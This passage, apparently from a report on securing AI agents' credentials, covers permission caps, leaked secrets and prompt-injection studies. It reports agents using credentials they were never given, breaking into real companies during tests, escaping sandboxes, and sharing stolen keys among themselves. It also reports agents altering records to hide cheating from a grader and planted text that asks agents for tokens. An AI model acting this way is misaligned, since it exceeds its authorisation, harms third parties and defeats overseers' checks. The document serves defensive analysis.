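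Such a mistake is also hard to notice afterwards because, as Saltzer and Schroeder observed, people rarely complain about having too much access. The billing page opens as expected, but the recipient is now an administrator, and anyone who steals the recipient's credentials gets the same powers. The intruder in the Sysdig case benefited from this kind of mistake, because someone had earlier given a function too much access.

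### Forbidding role creation or capping it

Infrastructure agents need these permissions because a new service usually needs a role to run under, and an agent that can't create roles can't set up the service by itself. A company can forbid role creation entirely, or allow it and cap the permissions a new role can hold.

Forbidding the agent to create roles works well when the set of services is stable, because engineers can create the roles in advance and the agent can deploy new versions under them. Google Cloud similarly recommends that if a deployment account only needs to update existing infrastructure, it should be able to update existing deployment templates in AWS but not create new ones.

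That is safer than what UNC6426 found, but updating a deployment template can still change the role under which a function runs. Hu and Khurshid use this as their example of delegation. The company would also have to restrict which roles the template can assign.

If an agent sets up new services every week, banning it from creating roles means an engineer must create one each time. People may then restore the agent's standing permission just to stop the requests. A cap on the agent's permissions suits this work better. AWS's *Creating a permissions boundary* describes a deployment role that has an administrator policy attached but can use only the permissions that also fall within a cap. The role can create other roles only if they carry the same cap.

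In the UNC6426 case, this arrangement would have made AWS refuse to create an uncapped administrator role. The cap in AWS's example allows the use of storage, logging and a few services for running code and connecting applications, but not virtual servers or databases. The attackers could still have read the stored files, but they couldn't have used the role to shut down the production servers and databases. A cap inside AWS also wouldn't have stopped them from publishing the code on GitHub.

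A company has to write the cap as though the agent had every permission the cap allows. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* gives the example of an administrator, María, who lets a colleague, Zhang, create users under a cap. When Zhang forgets to apply the cap, AWS refuses to create the user. But Zhang can create a user with access to stored files that he can't open himself, and AWS acknowledges that María is in effect trusting him with those files. An agent in Zhang's position could also create a user with more access than it has.

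Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, has a stricter built-in rule that generally stops users from creating a role with more rights than they already have. Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* warns new users that these restrictions can block some of their changes. The rule prevents Zhang's workaround, but it also requires an agent to hold every permission it hands out. An agent that sets up many kinds of service could then need a very powerful identity, so AWS's separate cap may be the better choice for it.

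AWS also requires a cap when outside companies use its temporary delegation feature to set up their products in customers' accounts. According to AWS's *Understanding permissions*, the company must register the cap with AWS in advance, and nobody can edit it afterwards. A company that wants different limits has to register a new cap and ask its customers to approve the change.

Capping permissions would only partly have fixed the billing request. If Claude had attached an administrator policy to a capped identity, the recipient would have received every permission the cap allowed, which is less than full control but probably much more than they needed to view the bills. Checking the grant against the request is still useful, because a cap broad enough for every role an agent might create will be too broad for most of them.

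Finally, a cap is a policy, so somebody has to be able to change it. In AWS's example, explicit denies prevent Zhang from editing the cap or removing it from any user. An agent that creates roles needs the same restriction. It also must not be able to create keys for any identity that can lift the cap, or run code as that identity. A company that lets an agent create capped roles without asking each time should still require human approval for any change to the cap.

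## Agents that find and use credentials they were not given

A cap limits what one identity can do, but an agent that finds a second credential can act under a different identity. Agents did this repeatedly in 2026. Most known cases involved no attacker, and the agent was trying to finish an assigned task.

Suppose a coding agent tries to download a private package and gets an authentication error. A file it can read on the laptop contains a colleague's token. The package server will accept that token because it can't check whether the person who set the task meant the agent to use it.

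Anthropic's auto mode has a usable rule for what counts as permission. The user's request defines what the agent may do, and anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The rule makes an exception for standard credential flows, such as a program using its own project's key. Neither the request nor the exception would cover a colleague's token that the agent found on its own.

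### Four causes of the same action

Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

- **Overeager behaviour.** The agent understands the goal and is trying to help, but goes further than the user would approve. Using a credential it happened to find is Anthropic's own example.
- **Honest mistake.** The agent misjudges how much an action will affect, for instance by taking a shared resource for a test one.
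- **Prompt injection.** Planted text redirects the agent to an attacker's task.
- **A misaligned model.** The agent pursues a goal of its own. When Anthropic described auto mode, it said it did not currently see this in practice.

Any of the four causes could lead the agent to use the colleague's token, and Anthropic's defence in each case is to block the action. The cause matters more for what happens to the token afterwards. An agent following an attacker's instructions may well send it to a stranger, while an overeager agent is more likely to use it only for the task, and the owner may never notice.

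Anthropic keeps an internal log of such misbehaviour. In one entry, the agent mentioned earlier went looking for other tokens after an authentication error. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal compute cluster. Anthropic attributes both to overeagerness, but the risks differ. The search could have given the agent more access. The upload, even if it gave the agent no new access, put a copy of the token where other people or programs might be able to read it.

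### How often agents do this

AI companies publish documents called system cards about a new model's abilities and risks. The figures in the card for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, cover broader categories than credential use. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of part of that card, Anthropic's monitoring found the model circumventing a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of completions and transferring data without authorisation in fewer than 0.0002%.

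A completion is a single response from the model, and a long task can take hundreds. If the cases were spread evenly, a rate of 0.01% of completions would affect about 3% of 300-completion tasks. The true share is probably lower, because a model that works around one restriction is likely to do it again in the same task. However, the measured rate leaves out any cases the monitoring missed.

An average over all tasks could also greatly understate how likely an agent is to look for another key just after being refused access, because most completions involve no obstacle. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, Anthropic had documented Mythos Preview searching for user credentials in this way before the company investigated its more serious incidents.

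### Gemini and the company that turned out to exist

The best-documented cases come from security tests. In May 2026 Irregular, an Israeli firm that tests models for AI companies, was running capture-the-flag exercises, in which Google's Gemini had to break into a practice network and retrieve hidden information. Irregular had invented a company as the target. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the company's name matched a real internet domain and that the test environment had unintended internet access.

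During a cybersecurity test, Gemini broke into the systems of three real companies. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Gemini guessed passwords until it got into the first, and entered the other two with login details it had found in public online repositories. It had been searching for the name of the test's target, but Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that the logins belonged to other companies.

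TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* quotes Heather Adkins, a Google vice-president, who said the model "guessed credentials to access websites it thought were part of the test" and stopped in all three cases. The systems were real, and Gemini stopped only after using the credentials to enter them.

Google informed the three companies and the federal authorities, but confirmed the incidents publicly only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked. Gulf News reports that Google compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which researchers look for weaknesses and report them. The comparison is poor because bug bounty researchers work under rules the company has published, and these three companies had not invited anyone.

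Irregular mentions only one case in which a model obtained publicly posted credentials, but press accounts of Gemini describe two. The difference may be because Irregular focuses on a single test scenario. It says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns.

OpenAI (2026) said in a statement of 4 August that, in the same kind of test, one of its models exploited a basic weakness in a real website whose name matched the fictional target's. The model then found credentials for the site and used them to operate it.

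### Anthropic's disclosures in July and September

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion in July, Anthropic searched its own records for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of 141,006 test runs led to unauthorised access to a real organisation. All six involved Irregular's test environment, and in each one Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access.

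Credentials played a part in each of the three incidents, and the models reacted differently when signs appeared that the targets were real:

| Model | Credentials | Reaction to signs that the target was real |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Extracted application and infrastructure credentials from a company | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Took a security company's credentials and used them to get further in | Persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation |
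| Internal research model | Read credentials from a page that a company had left exposed | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The Opus 4.7 incident had the most serious effects, because the model also reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model published a malicious software package on a public registry, intending the fictional company to install it. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the package, including a scanner at a security company. The package collected that company's credentials, and Mythos 5 used them.

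Early in the run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet it could see was staged, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026.

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools. Anthropic argued that the models believed they were in an exercise and that their instructions encouraged this belief. This defence is fair up to a point, but it is weaker for Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four runs that the system was real.

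The company has since become less confident in that defence. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, still blames weak containment but adds two faults in the models. One is motivated reasoning, meaning that a model may have interpreted the evidence so that it could keep believing it was in a simulation. The other is recklessness, a willingness to do harm on the real internet to complete a narrow task. In September the company admitted, as quoted by noze, that it shouldn't have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5's recklessness.

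The September assessment also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's system. The first search had missed it. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found the same four incidents.

Confusion about the internet is a less likely explanation for what happened in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, because the institute had deliberately switched access on. The prompt named the networks the agents could attack and listed several systems as out of bounds. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, nevertheless reused a GitHub token that another lab's agent had left publicly accessible. OpenAI says the model did this to check whether a system inside the test was contacting GitHub. The institute counted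 this as an unsanctioned action but acknowledged that nobody had told the agents how they could use the internet.

The token had passed from one company's agent to another's without anyone arranging it. Defenders who plan only for their own company's agents, or only for human thieves, would probably not have expected this.

### Tokens that a website gives to everyone

Anthropic's report of 9 October covers milder cases, some of them on government websites. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes two that involved access tokens, both with Mythos 5:

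- During a test, the model needed data from a local government's property map. It took working tokens from a settings file that the map sends to every visitor's browser, and queried the map's server directly.
- A researcher at Anthropic was using the model for ordinary work. It discovered that a state agency's public dashboard issues a token to any visitor, and used one to query the underlying database.

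In both cases the agent obtained data that the public normally has to pay for. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* adds that in the first case the model used the tokens because it couldn't click links on web pages as a person could.

It is debatable whether the agent was given these credentials, since the websites sent them to every visitor. But the agencies issued them so that browsers could display a map or a dashboard, not so that visitors could avoid a fee. A server can't check whether a bearer token is being used for its intended purpose unless somebody builds in a restriction. The agencies could have limited what their tokens allowed, and probably should have.

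Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Anthropic said these cases had "minimal real-world impact". That seems right for the two token cases. They matter mainly because the second happened in everyday use, so strange test conditions alone don't explain it.

### The Hugging Face intrusion, one credential at a time

The largest case began with ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. In July 2026, OpenAI was running the test on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could reach Artifactory, a service OpenAI hosted for installing software packages.

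OpenAI had given many of the agents the same Artifactory credential. In May, during training, agents began using it to leave notes for one another, which required no break-in. In late June, agents used a flaw in Artifactory to turn the shared credential into administrator credentials. OpenAI's responders removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July and resumed security tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had found another way to the internet through Artifactory and another way to leave notes.

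The agents guessed that Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to their test. What followed is easiest to understand as a series of credentials, each of which made others available:

1. **Fourteen user tokens.** On 10 July an agent found them in a public dataset on Hugging Face. It confirmed that they allowed writing to the platform and posted them on the agents' message board.
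2. **A production worker's credentials.** Early on 11 July an agent uploaded a dataset that caused one of the machines processing datasets for Hugging Face to disclose its own settings, including credentials. These were on the message board 26 minutes later.
3. **A node's temporary credentials.** That afternoon the agents began running commands on the workers. They collected the temporary credentials that the instance metadata service supplies to each machine, or node.
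4. **A connector secret.** Shortly before midnight an agent used a worker's service-account token to read a secret belonging to the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters, the groups of machines that run its software. With it, the agent could list about 54 destinations and obtained administrator-equivalent access to a cluster, at first only for reading its inventory.
5. **Stored production secrets.** Over the same two days agents obtained database credentials, a key to the company's private network, a key to its source code, tokens for its messaging platform and dozens of keys for outside services.
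6. **Signing material.** On 12 July an agent used it to forge a token that Hugging Face's internal storage accepted, and downloaded a 731 MB private file of test material.

In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one worker to having administrator and machine-level access in several clusters. By the end, they had run code on 41 workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

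The agents needed previously unknown flaws as well as credentials, because they had to get out of OpenAI's sandbox and onto the first worker. The flaw in the dataset system gave them access to one kind of machine, and they used the credentials they found on those machines to get into the clusters, the private network, the source code and the messaging platform. In doing so, the agents carried out the reach procedure, described earlier, against a real company.

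Signing keys don't quite fit that procedure, which assumes a fixed number of credentials. A server uses a signing key to mark tokens as genuine, so anyone who holds the key can make as many tokens as they like. Short expiry times don't help much, because the holder can make another token. An inventory of secrets should therefore list a signing key as giving access to everything that any token signed with it could open.

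The message board increased the risk because a credential that one agent found became available to all. One GPT-5.6 agent took a production credential from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset. When agents can write to a place that others can read, their combined access is a better guide to what a misbehaving agent can reach than its own identity, even if that identity is narrow.

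### Where limits held

Access controls stopped some of these attempts. OpenAI reports that a GPT-5.6 agent using temporary credentials from a worker node could read information about that node and the program on it, but the cluster denied it access to broader listings and stored secrets. Hugging Face had evidently given the node's identity few permissions, so the stolen credentials, though valid, were nearly useless for going further.

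But the service-account token on a similar worker could read the connector secret. An agent on such a worker could reach both credentials, so the strict limits on the first protected no more than the looser limits on the second. Least privilege has to cover every credential on a machine, which is tedious and easy to get wrong.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and that its published software was clean. An agent changed a private code repository and triggered an automatic build, but the change never reached production. OpenAI doesn't say that a control prevented this, so it may have been luck, or the agent may not have pursued it.

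Hugging Face could not have known that the intrusion came from a test that had gone wrong. Its staff reconstructed the events from more than 17,000 log entries and reported the intrusion to law enforcement as an attack by an unknown party. A victim cannot tell whether a stolen key is being used by a criminal or by an agent that went too far in pursuing its task, and the company had to revoke and replace its credentials in either case.

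### Inside OpenAI's own systems

OpenAI's infrastructure was also affected. On 19 July, in a separate run with a different internal model, agents found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in a part of Artifactory that anyone on the network could read. They used it to make a new administrator token. OpenAI says these events played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion.

From there the agents gained full control of a cluster and obtained tokens for OpenAI's cloud secret store, its identity and access management service and its build system. They read 956 secrets, including the master keys for Artifactory and credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also changed the network so that part of the internal research infrastructure was potentially open to internet traffic.

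A credential that can list and read a whole secret store exposes every secret in it. The better remedy is to make sure that no identity an agent might reach can read the whole store. Scattering 956 secrets through files and folders would be worse than keeping them in one store, because nobody could then say with confidence how many had been read.

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, after unusual requests related to identities. According to the timeline, the secrets were read two hours and forty minutes later, at 14:43, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. The alert came early enough to prevent the worst of the incident if someone had been able to tell immediately what it meant. An alert on 27 June had also led responders to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff had advised that there was no need to stop it.

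During the clean-up, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that the agents had used for messages. Revoking a stolen token doesn't remove an administrator account, so if responders had revoked only the credentials they knew about, the agents could still have used the 22 accounts to get back in.

### Why the agents kept going

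OpenAI mainly blames tasks that may have been impossible, models that persisted over long tasks, and messages between agents that drew other agents away from their goal. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded the models for probing their surroundings.

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's internal tests. Those 198 make up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved. This is strong evidence that being stuck was a major reason agents discussed a task. The unsolved tasks weren't necessarily impossible, since some may only have been very hard.

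The agents' persistence made this worse. OpenAI had trained the research model to be especially persistent, a quality that is useful in ordinary work. It also let the agents reason far more than its public products allow, and the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to probe the sandbox and join the message board.

The messages spread the behaviour from one agent to the next. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it believes they generalised from this to improvising their own channels. During one training run for the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed about the same, but the more serious ones, such as those sharing unintended data with other agents, increased sharply.

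OpenAI's most worrying finding is that training rewarded probing. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post that showed a particular time, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored the machine, discovered that its browser ran with full administrative rights, gave itself those rights and changed the post. It received a positive reward. OpenAI found that such probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model.

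Anthropic has some experimental evidence for the same idea. It trained a model on 80 real training tasks that were open to cheating, then tested it in simulated incidents. Anthropic reports that this model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated companies, while neither the same model before that training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. This test is more convincing than reviewing old transcripts because the experiment varied the training itself. However, another language model simulated all the results of the agent's actions, and the agent might have behaved differently on real systems.

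OpenAI calls the behaviour misaligned, although the agents were pursuing the assigned task and not, in Anthropic's phrase, a goal of their own. On Anthropic's list of four causes, it looks more like extreme overeagerness. That label doesn't fit very well either, because an overeager agent is trying to help, and these agents sometimes tried to alter or erase records to hide their cheating from the automatic grader. Anthropic's list was meant for a coding assistant with a user, and an agent that mainly seeks a high score, whether or not that helps anyone, falls somewhere between overeagerness and misalignment.

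### How far the missing safeguards explain it

OpenAI stresses that its customers don't use models in this way. The tests ran without the classifiers that block dangerous security work, the standing instructions given to OpenAI's products, or Auto-review, and the research model was a prototype.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the production software and instructions reduced that rate by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also ran Auto-review on some of the transcripts and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each.

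A hundredfold reduction is large, and it suggests that clear instructions and a well-designed harness prevent much of this behaviour. But OpenAI says the tendency "can drop" that far, which sounds like a favourable result rather than an average, and it refers to the ChatGPT setup in one part of its report and the Codex setup in another. The remaining risk also depends on the starting rate. For example, if one run in five compromised something without the safeguards (an invented figure), one in 500 would still do so with them.

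The experiment also measured attacks on infrastructure during a hacking test, where a model has good reason to consider breaking in. It doesn't directly measure how often a coding agent uses a colleague's token without permission. The cases in Anthropic's log and the researcher's query to the state agency's database are closer to what most companies would see, though there are only a few of them.

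Anthropic now recommends that organisations running such tests first confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle. It also recommends phrasing limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a model that discovers that a statement like "You do not have internet access" is false may draw the wrong conclusion.

The second recommendation is easy to apply in ordinary work, because it takes almost no effort to tell an agent to use only the project's own credentials and to stop and report any authentication error. The first is much harder to follow outside a test. Passwords expire, servers go down and colleagues forget to grant access, so a working agent will regularly face tasks that it can't finish with the credentials it has. Since an agent won't follow an instruction every time, it is safer to keep the colleague's token off the laptop.

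## How secrets leak through an agent's inputs, files and outputs

An agent can leak a secret it never uses, because reading the secret already creates copies. Suppose the agent investigating the empty sales report opens a configuration file to look up a database's name, and the same file holds the database password. The password can then travel a long way:

1. The agent program adds the file's text to the model's context, which is all the text the model works from when it chooses its next step.
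2. The program sends the context to the company that runs the model. It usually sends the whole conversation again at every step, so a password that enters at step 5 of a 40-step task goes out 35 times.
3. The program saves a transcript on the laptop, and the model provider and any monitoring tools may keep logs of their own.
4. If the conversation grows too long, the model may write a summary to replace it, and the password can end up in the summary. The same can happen when the agent briefs another agent.
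5. The model may copy the password into code, an error report or a request to an outside tool. If the agent commits that code, which saves it to the project's history, the password stays in the history even after someone deletes the line.

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) describe a similar path in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*. They work for Corvic AI, which makes a product that keeps secrets away from agents, but their main argument still holds. If a secret never enters the context, most of the later copies are never made. However, an agent that holds no secrets can still do damage with the access it has.

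A copy of the password in a public repository is much more dangerous than one held by a model provider under contract. The problem is that the company can no longer list every place where the password is stored.

### Why an instruction to keep a secret is not a control

A developer can tell the model never to reveal credentials, which makes disclosure less likely by an amount that varies with the model and the situation. The instruction can't guarantee secrecy, because it is only more text in the same context as the password, and nothing in the model marks the password as unprintable. It also can't prevent copies made before the model runs, since the program has to send the password to the provider first.

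The model also has to recognise that it is disclosing something. In a test described in Okta's *Phishing the agent*, an agent had to fill in an enquiry form on the website of an invented pie business. It put its whole credential store, including passwords and GitHub tokens, into the email field, although nobody had asked it for a password. Okta, which sells identity products, used a small model built without the usual restrictions, so a leading model would probably do much better.

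*Security post-mortem & suggestion*, a physician's account of building a medical app, describes a case closer to ordinary use. The physician had told Antigravity, Google's coding agent, to flag unsafe practices, and the agent confirmed in writing that it would. It then gave no warning when it put an API key in the part of the app that every visitor's browser downloads. Somebody copied the key and ran up about $6,700 in charges.

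A real control runs outside the model. For example, file permissions can stop the agent from opening a file, or a filter can remove known keys from a command's output before the model receives it. A filter misses keys it doesn't recognise, but text in a web page can't override it.

### One token wanted, a whole file read

In November 2026 the security company NordLayer described a leak that involved no attacker. According to TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, a quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to look in a configuration file for an access token to GitLab, where the company kept its code.

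The file also held production passwords, a token for the human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in ten separate sessions over three weeks, and each time its contents went to an outside AI service. When the assistant later encountered a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, it retrieved all of the computer's environment variables, which exposed more passwords.

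The assistant eventually noticed, wrote "I leaked secrets into this session's tool output", and recommended replacing the credentials. Vakaris Noreika, a NordLayer security expert, said that agents don't retain rules from one session to the next. The next session could therefore repeat the leak unless a person changes the file or the project's instructions.

TechRadar mentions no misuse of the passwords, and NordLayer has an interest in publicising the case because its monitoring product found it. The account is still plausible because every step resembles normal work. The engineer had a legitimate task, and the assistant needed the token. The most important mistake probably came earlier, when somebody stored the GitLab token in the same file as the production passwords. If the file had held only that token, the same ten sessions would have exposed one credential.

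### What GitGuardian counted

The best-known measurements of leaked secrets come from GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). GitGuardian sells software that detects leaked secrets, so it benefits from reporting large numbers, but it explains its method. It scans public GitHub commits for strings that match the known key formats of particular services, and uses machine learning to find passwords and other secrets with no standard format. Another model then removes strings that only look like secrets.

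The company found 28.65 million new secrets in public commits made in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Public commits grew even faster, by about 43%, so the number of secrets per commit fell by roughly 6%. The rise in the total therefore reflects growth in published code and doesn't show that developers became more careless.

These totals also depend on the detector. Kenney and colleagues cite GitGuardian's earlier count of 23.8 million for 2024, but a 34% rise to 28.65 million implies only about 21.4 million for that year. The figures probably differ because GitGuardian improved its filter and ran it again on the older data.

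Agents have added a new place for secrets to leak, the MCP configuration files that tell an agent which outside tools to connect to. GitGuardian found 24,008 unique secrets in publicly posted MCP configuration files and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked when it found them. This is partly because many official setup guides show the user typing a key straight into the file. The number is tiny beside 28.65 million, but a tool's key often gives access to a live database or a paid service.

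Keys also turn up in the instruction files developers write to tell an agent how to work on a project. *The New .env*, a paper by Radware, which sells security products, found confirmed or probable keys in 0.48% of 29,609 such files written for Google's Gemini. Putting a key in one of these files is risky even in a private project, because agents normally load the file at the start of every session and send the key to the provider each time.

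GitGuardian found that 3.2% of public commits made with Claude Code in 2025 leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. It identified the Claude Code commits by a line that credits Claude as co-author. GitGuardian warns against reading the gap as simply a failure of the tool, since a person decides what to accept and publish.

There are other reasons to doubt that the agent caused the difference. From April onward, the Claude Code commits contained about twice as many lines on average, so twice as many leaks would mean about the same rate per line. People who use a coding agent may also be less experienced, or may build more apps that need keys for outside services. The comparison doesn't control for any of these differences.

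Claude Code's rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the human rate, but fell to 13 by December, about the same as for humans. GitGuardian notes that the fall followed the release of a better model in late September, but the difference in commit size had also disappeared by the end of the year.

GitGuardian presumably counted the yearly and monthly figures differently, because a yearly average of 3.2% can't be higher than the worst month, which was 3.1%. Going by the monthly figures, the gap over the whole year was probably somewhat less than twofold.

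GitGuardian also analysed data that malware called Shai-Hulud 2 had stolen from 6,943 machines, 59% of them build machines. The machines held 33,185 unique secrets, and each one that still worked appeared in about eight places on the same machine. Deleting a password from one configuration file may therefore leave about seven copies that an agent can read. Many leaked secrets also stay valid for years.

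### METR's agent and the $600,000 key

An outsider who can talk to an agent may be able to get its secrets just by asking. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, reported that this happened to one of its researchers in March 2026.

The researcher was running agents on a rented cloud server, through an app built largely with AI. The app was open to the internet but was supposed to require a Google login. A flaw silently disabled the login, and for several days anyone could use the agents. The server held an API key for METR's general account with a model developer. An attacker found the app and got the key by asking an agent for it.

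The attacker also added a login key to the server to keep access. Over three weeks they used about $600,000 in credits, which the developer had given METR for free. METR believes the attacker obtained no sensitive information, and the stolen key worked only for public models.

An instruction to refuse such requests might have slowed the attacker down, but somebody who can add a login key to a server can probably read an API key stored on it even if the agent refuses. The failures were in the login and in the decision to keep an organisation's key on a personal server.

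METR says the theft went unnoticed for so long because its staff were used to huge workloads and odd error messages, and its usage dashboard didn't show all of them the requests that the developer had rejected for exceeding limits. The credits were also free, so METR received no bill, and keys of this kind had no spending limit. METR has since added spending alerts where it can. If the attacker spent at an even rate, an alert set at $10,000 would have gone off within the first day.

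### Text planted in build systems

Most agents don't take orders from strangers as METR's did, but many read text that strangers write. An attacker can use planted text to extract a secret if the agent has access to private data, reads material from outsiders and can send data out. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) reports that an assessment of 100 commercial and publicly available agents found all three conditions in 98 of them. The assessment scored what the agents could do and how well they were defended, so the figure doesn't count successful attacks.

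Build systems on GitHub are an obvious target. Anyone with an account can usually post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public project. Many projects now have an agent that reads and labels each new issue or reviews code changes from outsiders. That agent often runs on a build machine with a token for the project and sometimes other secrets.

In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined 13,392 automated workflows that use AI. They checked whether an outsider's text could reach an agent, or could shape an agent's answer that a later script trusted. They confirmed that 496 of the workflows (3.7%) were exploitable. Not all of these would leak a secret, because some might only let an outsider change labels.

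They also found that only 21 of 1,033 reusable components for such workflows let a project restrict who can trigger them. The full count overstates the problem because only 160 of the components ran an agent with tools, but at least 139 of those 160 lacked this option.

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models obey planted text by running real workflows in temporary projects. Six of the nine models compared resisted every attack placed in the text of an issue or a proposed change. Two other attacks used an instruction file included in the proposed change. Both succeeded against seven of the nine models, and only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted them.

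The difference comes mainly from the software around the model, which loaded the outsider's instruction file as if the project's owners had written it. In one comparison, a request for Google's API key failed in all five runs when it was in the description of the proposed change, and succeeded in all five when it was in the file. Isbarov and colleagues had changed a setting in Google's workflow so that the project's secrets were available when outsiders proposed changes. They consider this the natural setup for fully automatic review, but a project that keeps the original setting is safer. Five runs are too few to show that a failed attack would always fail.

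They then measured some defences. Four of the nine attacks in this part of the study went after credentials:

| Defence | Credential attacks that still worked (of 4) | Ordinary reviews that still worked (of 5) |
| :- | -: | -: |
| None | 4 | 5 |
| Don't save the project's token in the working folder | 1 | 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools, including the command line | 0 | 4 |
| Remove instruction files from the proposed change | 1 | 4 |

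The standard step that copies a project onto the build machine also saved the token there in a file the agent could read. Adding one line (`persist-credentials: false`) prevents this and had no downside in these tests.

Real attacks of this kind exist but are rare. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 143 million GitHub issues, proposed changes and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but an agent receives. They found 43 attacks, or one in 3.3 million items, and 19 of them tried to steal the agent's secrets. One was a bug report for Google's Gemini coding tool that would have looked ordinary to a maintainer but included a hidden request for the project's agent to expose its token.

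The attackers chose their targets carefully. More than half of the attacks addressed a particular agent that the project ran, and 19 were aimed at projects belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Security researchers probably carried out some of the attacks. The security firm Novee, for instance, has presented flaws in the coding agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that an attacker could exploit with a single issue. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Novee found these flaws in the companies' own projects, where the agents ran with default settings.

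Nakibly and Babo couldn't tell how many of the 43 attacks had worked at the time. When they replayed the attacks on five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. None succeeded after the hidden comments were stripped out. The census leaves out attacks written in plain view, which stripping comments wouldn't stop, so the true number of attacks is higher.

### How often prompt injection succeeds

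Most current figures on how often these attacks succeed come from companies that sell AI models or security. The largest public test was a competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), written partly by staff of Gray Swan and Meta, reports that every model failed at least some of the time.

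Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, partly from a Gray Swan test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) summarise them. Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) reports OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Sol. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes the only academic test cited here, in which researchers from three universities in Canada, China and Sweden used small models they had retrained to resist attacks.

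| Who ran the test | Target | Attacks that succeeded |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Gray Swan, with Meta staff | 13 models | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model |
| Anthropic, with Gray Swan's test | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% on one attempt, 2.0% within 15 |
| Anthropic, with Gray Swan's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% within 15 attempts |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 in a browser | 3.7% without safeguards, none in 129 scenarios with them |
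| OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol | About 2.9% |
| Three universities | Small retrained models | Under 0.5% for ready-made attacks; up to 10% of 40 known weak spots for persistent ones |

The rows aren't comparable because each test used its own attacks and its own definition of success. Anthropic also chose to publish its comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, in which its own model came first. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is impressive, but if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%.

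Claims about the number of attacks a company has trained against deserve some suspicion too. In one of the universities' experiments, a model retrained on 7,132 successful attacks was easier to hijack than one retrained on 4,282. New attacks hijacked the model with more training attacks in up to 47.5% of test tasks, compared with 27.5% for the other model. The researchers think the larger collection mostly repeated a few tricks in different words.

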